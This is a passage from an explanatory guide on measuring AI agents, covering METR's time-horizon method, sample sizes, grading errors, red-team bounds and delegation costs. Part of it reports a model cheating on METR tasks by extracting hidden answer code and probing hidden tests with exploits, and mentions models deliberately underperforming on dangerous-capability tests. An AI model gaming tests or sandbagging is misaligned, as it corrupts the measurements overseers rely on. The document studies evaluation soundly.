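For p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. With natural logarithms, the average slope on METR's original tasks was about 0.87, so the 80% horizon is (1/4)^(1/0.87), or about 0.2, times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

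The ratio depends heavily on the slope. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.59. The two slopes give the following success rates for agents with the same 12-hour horizon:

| Task length | Slope 0.87 | Slope 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 72% | 66% |
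| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% | 40% |

The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon. New successes on very long tasks can therefore shorten a model's 80% horizon by flattening the fitted curve.

### Which tasks are in the suite

METR has published the descriptions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, METR excluded these tasks and refitted the curves. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

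METR found little sign that memorised answers explained the drop. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and in simple checks the model did not seem to have memorised the relevant ones. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks in a set called RE-Bench. On four of these, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. The tasks reward patient optimisation, which Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon.

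METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical decision. The confidence intervals include this uncertainty, which is why they often extend by a factor of two in both directions. For Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But the bootstrap draws only from task families that METR built, so the interval doesn't cover kinds of work missing from the suite.

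The problem is worst for the strongest models, because the suite has few tasks hard enough for them. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none is longer than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

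### Runs in which the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. Its horizon depends on how METR scores such runs:

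| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The first rule makes the most sense for a company deciding what to hand over, since a customer whose bug is still there gains nothing from a passed test. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the runs would be harmless if cheating were equally common on all tasks, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

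In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

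### The shape of the curve

A weakness of the logistic curve is that better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. METR calculated that Opus 4.6's horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9 if it had succeeded in every run at every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing some.

A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve flatter and move its 50% crossing to longer tasks. Removing those failures lets the curve fall more steeply, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. If a model has hardly any data beyond its horizon, there is little to constrain the curve at longer task lengths.

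METR tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the rest, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. That curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

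Nguyen and Fithian also used a shared slope but allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with length. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of 5 and 25 minutes were about equally hard for the models. A model needs only a small gain in ability to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, and a much larger one to move it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. Their curves predicted the results of left-out task families better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now old. But tasks of several days could have a flat stretch too, and there are not yet enough of them to tell.

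### Whose hours

The task lengths on the horizontal axis are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Because of these errors, several of the longest recorded times are probably too long by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of recent models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

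Other corrections raise the time horizons. METR measures task length using only successful human attempts, which can underestimate it, because a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because many people failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

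METR's testers are new to the work, which matters even more for a company. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software on a small set of real changes, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.59, and a company's own engineer logged an hour on a similar bug. The curve gives a success rate of 81% for a one-hour task, but 63% to 44% if the bug would take a contractor 5 to 18 hours.

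The same difference may explain part of the gap between METR's results and figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. By comparison, an agent with the 11.3-hour time horizon that METR estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed on roughly 70% to 76% of three-hour tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of tasks that AI can do in actual research.

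If OpenAI is counting its own researchers' hours, though, three of those hours might correspond to 15 or more contractor hours, and the curve would predict a success rate of about 45% or less. So the two sets of figures may be less contradictory than they look, but Naam is right that nobody should apply METR's horizon directly to a company's timesheets.

Tasks also differ in ways other than length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

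### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. In tests where an agent operates a computer through its screen or browser, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The creators of one such test had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, an error people rarely make. The values are out of date because the models are old, but one model could clearly have very different horizons in different kinds of work.

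For most benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and the approximate lengths of the tasks. It assumed the average slope from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. When METR compared this shortcut with the full method on its own tasks, the two horizons were usually within 25% of each other. Once the slope is fixed, the horizon is largely the overall score in other units, though a horizon of two hours is easier to picture than a score of 58%.

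The method fails where longer tasks aren't harder. METR requires that doubling the length multiply the odds of failure by at least 1.28 for at least half of the models, and questions about videos don't meet this standard. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, the model's horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes of video, which isn't a useful measure. A question about a long film may depend on only a few scenes, so the number of steps needed to answer it doesn't grow with the running time.

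Price was no better a predictor of success. Among the freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer, which have known fees, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with the fee, though one would expect a $1,000 job to take longer and be harder than a $100 job. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble those in other programming tests where length does predict success, and Kwa wrote later that he still didn't know the reason. Perhaps fees reflect how urgently a client needs the work as much as how many hours it takes. A company that gave an agent its lowest-budget tasks might do no better than if it had chosen them at random.

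### Few tasks and a long trend

Critics of METR's chart have pointed out that few tasks determined its 2025 estimates. For much of that year, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite of 170 tasks contained only 14 in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated horizon was 59 minutes, succeeded in about 60% of runs on tasks of one to two hours and failed all of the about six tasks of two to four hours. Two more solvable tasks in the longer group could have changed its estimate considerably. The task topics were also public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar tasks, even without intending to influence METR's results.

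METR's main reply is that the long-run trend matters more than any single model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over this period, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, or nearly 12 doublings. If o3's true horizon were only 55 minutes, there would be one fewer doubling, and the doubling time would be about 9% longer.

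Many errors also affect all the models alike. If every human time in the suite were twice too long, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the slope of the trend line unchanged. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks would also shift every horizon without changing the slope. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports METR on this point. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

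The trend is more vulnerable to errors that grow with task length. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, and Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, where annotators estimated how long each fix would take someone familiar with the code, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own suite. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the difference arose because the annotators underestimated the time a contractor would need by more for easy fixes than for hard ones.

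Even if the trend is right, it mainly helps forecasters, who can tolerate a twofold error in a horizon because it shifts a predicted date by about one doubling time. A company that wants to know whether today's agent can handle its four-hour tickets needs a more accurate estimate.

### Kwa's list of misreadings

In a note that METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, addressed common misreadings of the time horizon. It measures how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work on its own, and an agent usually takes much less time. The estimates are also not precise enough to rank models. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the last.

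He also warned against speculating about horizons of months or years. All the tasks in METR's suite at the time were self-contained, while most projects of that length involve other people. An agent with a "three-year horizon" might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or to do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks in which an agent works with a person over several exchanges, so it couldn't distinguish these two possibilities from its data.

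Kwa warns that a 50% horizon of X hours doesn't mean a company can delegate every task shorter than X hours. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are costly or hard to spot. The curve for Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, predicts failure on nearly one in five one-hour tasks and reaches 98% success only at about one minute. With the steeper average slope, it would reach 98% at about eight minutes. Neither estimate of the 98% horizon is trustworthy, because the logistic curve fits poorly for such short tasks and METR has far too few of them to check it.

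A doubled time horizon also doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take an engineer longer to sort out. To work out the time saved, Kwa would want records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing parts of the work themselves, none of which a time horizon measures.

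## What a sample allows an evaluator to claim

A software company that has tested an agent might want to say that the agent can fix a bug in its payment code, that it fixes 72% of the bugs customers report, that it almost never breaks working code, or that it can't find security holes in the company's product. These claims need very different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent can do such a task | One valid success |
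| It succeeds on a stated share of the class | A random sample of tasks from the class |
| It almost never fails | Hundreds or thousands of different tasks with few or no failures |
| It can't do such a task | Repeated failure under the best conditions anyone can give it, and even this only limits how often it could succeed |

### One valid success

If an agent succeeds at a task once, its success probability on that task is above zero, whatever happened in its other runs. The success has to be valid, though. Someone guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 94% chance of at least one right answer in ten tries. An agent can also pass a programming task because it remembers the published fix or because the tests are too weak. The evaluator should therefore read the record of the successful run, which doesn't take long when there is only one.

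Saying that an agent "can" do a task also claims less than most people assume. An agent that fixes a bug in one run out of 128 can fix it, but nobody would give it the job on that basis. The evaluator should report how many attempts the success took.

### Meeting a required standard

A claim about a success rate needs a random sample and an uncertainty interval. If a buyer has set a minimum rate, the evaluator should compare the whole interval with it, and may find that she can't tell whether the system meets it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, counts a promised 5% limit on violations as kept if the whole 95% interval is at or below 5%, broken if the whole interval is above 5%, and undetermined otherwise.

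*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on current Australian clinical policy, gives an undetermined result. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. The required standard of 95% lies inside that interval, so the model might or might not meet it. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, the test would need about 350 questions to show that it falls short. Before a correction to the answer key, the estimate was about 205 questions.

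The benchmark's creators raised the standard from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results, and they list this as a limitation. The interval includes both values, so the verdict is the same under either, but an evaluator who can move the standard after seeing results can often choose the verdict. The model was also the best of 28, so its score may be high partly by luck.

When failures are costly, evaluators usually require evidence that an agent is reliable enough before accepting it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an invented example of a customer-support system that is allowed to fail seriously in at most 2.5% of cases. Its estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support accepting it, though testing more cases might provide enough evidence.

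### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks independently from the class, runs the agent once on each, and sees no failures. If the agent's failure rate across the class is q, the chance of this result is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which the chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

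n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Success rate the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The exact minimum for a 99% claim is 299 tasks. For 99.9%, it is about 2,995, the figure that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives for software that reads critical fields in financial documents. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a claim of at most one failure in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes proving mathematically that a program works on most inputs and sampling only the rest. If a proof covered all but a thousandth of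 the inputs, about three million runs on the remainder would be enough. Nobody can prove much about a language model this way, but if a company has ordinary software block every refund above $500, it needs no sample to show that the agent never pays one out.

The factor of 3 comes from a one-sided 95% bound, and other conventions give other factors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate of models that had no failures on a million arithmetic problems. This is 5.3/n, which corresponds to a two-sided 99% interval. The rule of three would give 0.0003% for the same data.

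An agent has to be much better than 99% to have a good chance of passing a 299-task test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it passes only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate can be no more than about one in 2,800. An evaluator who wants to allow for one failure can plan a test of 473 tasks, but she has to decide this beforehand. If she starts with 299 tasks and adds more whenever a failure turns up, she gives the agent several chances to pass, and the risk of a false claim is no longer limited to 5%.

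Some agents have to meet several limits at once. A refund agent might have separate limits for paying the wrong amount, paying the wrong person and revealing private data. With five such limits, the evaluator can keep the total risk of a false claim at 5% by allowing 1% for each. This raises the factor from 3.0 to 4.6, so she needs 459 tasks without any of the five kinds of failure to claim a success rate of at least 99% on each limit.

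### Three hundred runs on thirty tasks

An evaluator with only 30 tasks might run the agent ten times on each. If all 300 runs succeed, can she claim a 99% success rate?

She can't, because the agent might resemble agent A, which always fails on certain tasks. Suppose it always fails on 5% of the class. The chance that 30 randomly drawn tasks include none of these is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, and the agent will then succeed in all 300 runs, or in 3,000 runs of the same tasks. Repeating the same tasks can't reveal these failures, so the evaluator can claim only what 30 tasks support, which is about 90%.

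If every task had the same small chance of failure, as for agent B, the 300 runs would be as informative as single runs on 300 different tasks. But a test without failures can't show which kind of agent she has, because the estimated variance is zero both between tasks and between runs. On the LeetCode problems that Zhou and colleagues used, models usually either passed a given problem every time or failed it every time, so it is risky to assume that the agent is like agent B.

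Several fields on one badly scanned invoice are likely to fail together, so 2,995 fields from 200 invoices are not 2,995 independent tests. Three hundred different tasks can have the same problem if they come from only 30 families.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) used language models to translate plain English into SysML v2, a formal language for describing engineered systems, and to revise the result until a checker found no errors. All 604 cases eventually passed. The paper claims a success rate of at least 99.51% for cases drawn from the same mixture of four models, and says that this doesn't extend to arbitrary inputs. Even this claim may be too strong for new prompts, because each case combines a prompt with a model. If the four models all received the same 151 prompts, which would make 604 cases, the guaranteed rate for new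 prompts is only about 98%. A translation can also pass the checker without meaning the same as the English.

### Grading errors

A claim of 99% success allows so few failures that a small grading error can ruin the test. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of good results, a perfect agent will be marked as failing about three tasks in 300, and it has only a 5% chance of being marked as passing all 300.

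Wrong acceptances are more dangerous, because they make the record look clean when it isn't. Let g be the share of all tasks on which the agent fails and the grader accepts the result anyway. With no recorded failures in n tasks, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about

3/n + g

If g is 1% or more, no number of tasks can support a 99% claim. The g of published graders can be much higher. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests.

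A person needs to check results that the grader accepted as well as those it rejected. Checking every recorded failure is manageable, since there will be few of them, but it removes only the wrong rejections and leaves all the wrong acceptances, so it can only raise the agent's recorded success rate. To show that g is below 1%, the person would have to check about 300 randomly chosen results and find no mistakes, which is as much work as grading a whole 300-task test by hand. The automatic grader therefore saves work only if the company can reuse it on later versions of the agent and it doesn't make new kinds of mistakes on them.

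### Tasks that an agent never solves

The zero-failure rule also applies to zero successes. If an agent fails on all of 300 randomly drawn tasks, the evaluator can claim that it succeeds on less than about 1% of the class. Likewise, if all 300 runs on one task fail, the evaluator can claim that the agent's success probability on that task is below about 1%, but neither result shows that the agent can't succeed.

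An agent with a 0.5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 50% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. Over 1,024 attempts, it has a more than 99% chance of solving the task at least once. A programmer with good tests, or an attacker who can keep trying, can therefore use the agent to solve that task.

Ye works out the consequences for a whole test set, with an example of 1,060 mathematics problems and two small language models. The second model is the first after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each model attempted every problem 128 times. The original model solved 89.1% of the problems at least once, and the retrained one solved 87.1%. Researchers have argued about whether such training puts some problems out of a model's reach, and the lower figure could easily be taken as evidence that it does.

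The data don't support this conclusion. The original model never solved 116 of the problems, but if it had a one-in-a-million chance of solving each of them per attempt, there would still be a 98.5% probability that all 14,848 attempts failed. The results therefore don't rule out that the model could solve every problem on the list. The 95% interval for the share of solvable problems runs from 89.1% to 100% for the original model and from 87.1% to 100% for the retrained one, and only the lower ends are informative.

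The same difficulty arises for any number of attempts much larger than the evaluator made. Ye's interval for the original model's chance of at least one success in 1,024 runs is 88.5% to 100%. A common shortcut treats the observed success rates as the true ones, so a problem with no successes in 128 runs counts as impossible. Its interval of 87.1% to 90.9% is far narrower than the data justify.

The results do support a claim about how often the models solve problems. The original model solves between 57% and 65% of the problems at least half the time, and the retrained model solves between 67% and 72% of them at least half the time. Ye's interval for the difference is 1.5 to 15.6 percentage points in favour of the retrained model. This interval applies to these 1,060 problems, as graded by the program that checked the answers.

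### Weak prompts and small budgets

All these limits apply to the agent as the evaluator set it up. A better prompt, another harness or more time can turn failures into successes. Rewording the tasks can also change the score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, compared seven small open models on original and reworded versions of eight kinds of task. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the model's score on the original wording was systematically higher or lower than on the reworded versions, by up to 15 percentage points.

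*Capability elicitation* means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, published guidance on it in July 2026, titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The Network warns that poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. It asks evaluators to record how much reasoning they allowed, how many attempts they counted, which company's servers ran the model, and whether its safeguards were on. A model that refuses a request has failed the task, but the refusal doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

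Elicitation can also inflate a score if the evaluator tunes the prompt to the test tasks. The Network therefore recommends using separate tasks for tuning and for the final result, and suggests starting with 20% to 30% of the tasks reserved for the final result. In a benchmark of 300 tasks, that is 60 to 90 tasks, and even a perfect result on them supports a success rate of only about 95% to 97%. An evaluator who wants to claim 99% needs a larger benchmark or a smaller share for tuning.

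### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers and government institutes also test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance through a cyberattack. In these tests a low success rate suggests that the model is safe, so poor prompts, small budgets and graders that miss successes all make it look safer than it is. The same would happen if the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

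The claim people most want to hear, that the model can't do something, is the one that testing supports least well. One valid success is enough to disprove it. If the model fails, an evaluator can say that it failed a certain number of tasks, with certain tools, a certain budget and the safeguards switched off. She must then judge whether an attacker with more money or patience would also fail, and she can support that judgement by showing that results stopped improving as she increased the budget.

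Another kind of test sends harmful requests to a model with its safeguards on and counts the harmful answers. Evaluators use it to support a claim that the model almost never gives one, so the zero-failure rule applies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied the rule to eight sets of test requests. Seven are large enough to support a claim that the rate of harmful answers is below 1%, but none is large enough to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT (313 requests) and a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench (520 requests). If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, that shows only that its rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

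Even this bound is valid only if the test requests are a random sample of those the model will get, but attackers deliberately look for wordings that work, and they can try again. If a model answers 0.57% of harmful requests, someone who makes 200 independent harmful requests has a 68% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The bound is useful for comparing models or versions on similar requests, but it is little help in predicting how well a model would resist a determined attacker.

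### What NIST's draft asks for

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2 covers how evaluators should report results from automated benchmarks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff at organizations that test AI systems.

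Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarizes the draft's advice on reporting, which includes Practice 3.3, "Report Qualified Claims". Evaluators should state what they want to measure, whether the benchmark measures it directly or by proxy, and how they will use the result. They should give confidence intervals or standard errors and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers. The draft also suggests publishing results for individual tasks alongside the average, and recommends releasing transcripts of the runs as an emerging practice.

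The Princeton researchers supported this. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* also asked NIST to make repeated runs of each task a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The researchers wanted reports to include the variation between runs of each task, the effect of rewording, and the worst failures as well as the average. They argued that evaluators should state whether the agent will work alone or with a person checking it, because 90% accuracy may be enough with a person checking but not when the agent works alone.

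Evaluators need repeated runs to make any claim about consistency. For a claim about the average success rate across a class, the draft's more flexible treatment seems right, since a fixed requirement for repeated runs could lead evaluators with small budgets to test fewer tasks. The request for the worst failures is easier to support, because a badly formatted reply and a deleted database each count as one failure in a success rate.

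The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that NIST's draft addresses technical readers, but insurers and others who may not understand a confidence interval also use the results. The organization asked NIST to explain how to communicate the limits of a result to these readers and how often to repeat a test as systems change.

NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The International Network's guidance from July 2026 still refers to the initial public draft. In August, NIST released a draft of a separate document, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations. The comment period closed on October 6.

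### An overstated claim, rewritten

*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns about companies that test a model on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim it has a broad ability. An evaluator can likewise overstate a correct success rate by claiming it for a broader range of tasks than the test supports.

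Suppose the supplier of the software company's agent sees the results on the 150 tickets and advertises: "Our agent fixes 72% of software bugs." The results support this version:

> We drew 150 bugs at random from the 2,000 that one company's engineers closed last year, 50 from each of three kinds. The agent had one attempt at each. Its fixes passed the automated tests for 90% of the first kind, 60% of the second and 20% of the third. Weighting these rates by each kind's share of the 2,000 bugs gives an estimated overall pass rate of 72% (95% interval: 66% to 78%). The interval allows for the choice of bugs and for luck in the runs. It doesn't allow for mistakes in the tests, because no engineer reviewed the fixes.

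The supplier would also have to name the model, the harness and the budget, since changing any of them could change the result. If this is too long for an advertisement, the supplier can use a shorter sentence that still gives the class, the sample, the number of runs per task and the error: "Based on one attempt at each of 150 randomly chosen bugs, our agent's fixes would pass the tests for an estimated 66% to 78% of the bugs one company closed last year."

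## Deciding what to delegate and how much to check

A company needs to know more than an agent's success rate to decide whether to give it work. One failure in ten may be a minor annoyance for some tasks and a disaster for others. To compare its options, the company also needs rough estimates of what a failure costs, what the same work costs when a person does it, and how easily someone can spot a bad result.

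### Three ways to fix a bug

The software company's agent fixed 90% of the single-file bugs in its test. Suppose an engineer's time to fix such a bug costs $60 (h), checking the agent's fix costs $10 (c), and a bad fix that reaches customers costs $600 on average (L). If p is the agent's success rate, the expected costs per bug are:

| Option | Formula | Cost at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer fixes it by hand | h | $60 |
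| The agent fixes it, nobody checks | (1 − p) × L | $60 |
| The agent fixes it, an engineer checks and redoes the failures | c + (1 − p) × h | $16 |

These formulas assume that the engineer's own fixes always work, that the agent's runs are free, and that a check catches every bad fix without rejecting good ones.

Unchecked delegation saves nothing here, because a $600 loss on one bug in ten averages $60 per bug, which cancels the $60 saved in engineering time. Checking is worth its cost because it turns a $600 loss into a $60 repair. If each run costs $4, both kinds of delegation become $4 more expensive, and unchecked delegation becomes the worst of the three options.

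The formulas give two break-even success rates. Delegating with a check is cheaper than working by hand if p is above c/h, which is 17% here. Dropping the check is worthwhile only if p is above 1 − c/(L − h), or 98.1%. The agent fixed 45 of 50 bugs, which gives a Wilson interval of 79% to 96%. This lies entirely between the two rates, so the company can choose checked delegation without testing the agent on more bugs. Even if engineers would accept only half of the fixes that pass the automated tests, checked delegation costs $43, compared with $60 for working by hand.

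Splitting the bugs into kinds can lower the cost further. Suppose 80% of the single-file bugs come with steps to reproduce them, and the agent fixes 99% of those but only 54% of the rest, so its average success rate is still 90%.

| Option | With steps (p = 0.99) | Without steps (p = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $60 | $60 |
| Delegated, unchecked | $6 | $276 |
| Delegated, checked | $10.60 | $37.60 |

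The company should check only the bugs without steps. The average cost is then 0.8 × $6 + 0.2 × $37.60, or about $12.30, compared with $16 for checking everything.

Patwardhan and colleagues used the formula for checked delegation, plus the price of the model's work, to estimate savings on the 220 published GDPval tasks. On average, a task took a professional 404 minutes, worth $361, and reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes, worth $86. On price alone, the professional cost 474 times as much as GPT-5. Including the cost of review and of redoing the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5's work fell short reduced that ratio to 1.18. GPT-4o's work was good enough on 12.5% of tasks, below the break-even point of 24% (86/361), so trying it first cost more than doing every task by hand.

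Newer models do better, but review costs limit the saving. At GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate of 60%, working by hand would cost 1.6 times as much as working with the model, or 2.0 times if ties count as successes. This assumes that reviews still cost $86 and ignores the price of the model. If a professional reviewed every result, even a perfect model could not raise the ratio above 4.2.

Many companies lack the figures for this comparison. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into production or pilot use and surveyed the builders of 86 such systems. Only 39% of the builders who answered the question had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or a person. The rest may know their agent's success rate but not what the work would cost without it.

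### Checks that miss failures

If a check catches only a share d of the agent's failures, the cost of checked delegation becomes

c + (1 − p) × (d × h + (1 − d) × L)

With d at 80%, the average cost for the single-file bugs rises from $16 to $26.80. If the engineer also wrongly rejects a tenth of the good fixes and redoes them, that adds another $5.40.

Missed failures matter most where the agent fails often. For bugs without steps to reproduce, delegating with a check now costs $87, more than the $60 for an engineer. Delegating them is worthwhile only if the check catches more than 91% of the bad fixes. Otherwise, engineers should fix those bugs themselves and leave the agent the easy ones, at an average cost of $16.80.

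*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how carefully to check the result. In the model, more careful checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The worker puts in all the effort, but the employer bears most of the harm from failures, so the worker's best choice may be bad for the employer.

In an example that illustrates the theory, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12, and 30% of the worker's effort is also subtracted from the employer's value. If a task takes 2 points of effort by hand, doing it by hand is worth 2.5 points to the worker and delegating it unchecked is worth 3.1. For the employer, the same switch lowers the value from 6.9 points to 4.9. A worker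 who is bad at spotting errors will therefore delegate without checking. A worker who can catch 71% of errors for 0.6 points of effort will delegate and check, which raises the employer's value to 9.4.

Small differences can change behaviour abruptly in this model. If doing a task by hand takes 1.3 points of effort, the worker who checks poorly is still better off doing it by hand. At 1.5 points, that worker hands over every task, and the employer's value drops from about 7.1 to 4.9. The points are invented, so they can't predict what happens in a real office, but the example shows how a company could lose money on an agent that its employees are glad to use.

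Huang and colleagues also cite studies in which people relied on AI more for harder tasks, even when it was less accurate on them, and checked less carefully under time pressure. A company that measures d on easy bugs may therefore overestimate it for hard ones. The company can measure d directly by slipping known bad fixes into the engineers' queue and counting how many they catch.

### Kinds of task that look reliable by luck

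The $12.30 plan requires the company to know which bugs the agent fixes 99% of the time. The company could make serious mistakes if it tried to find out by sorting its test results into many kinds of bug and trusting the agent with the kinds on which it never failed.

Suppose the company uses agent B, which has a 70% chance of success on every task, and tests it on five tickets for each of 20 kinds of bug. The agent has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of fixing all five tickets of a given kind. The company can expect three or four perfect records among the 20 kinds, and has a 97% chance of at least one. It would then leave those kinds unchecked, expecting almost no failures, but the agent would fail on 30% of those bugs. Each unchecked bug would cost $180 on average, compared with $28 for a checked one.

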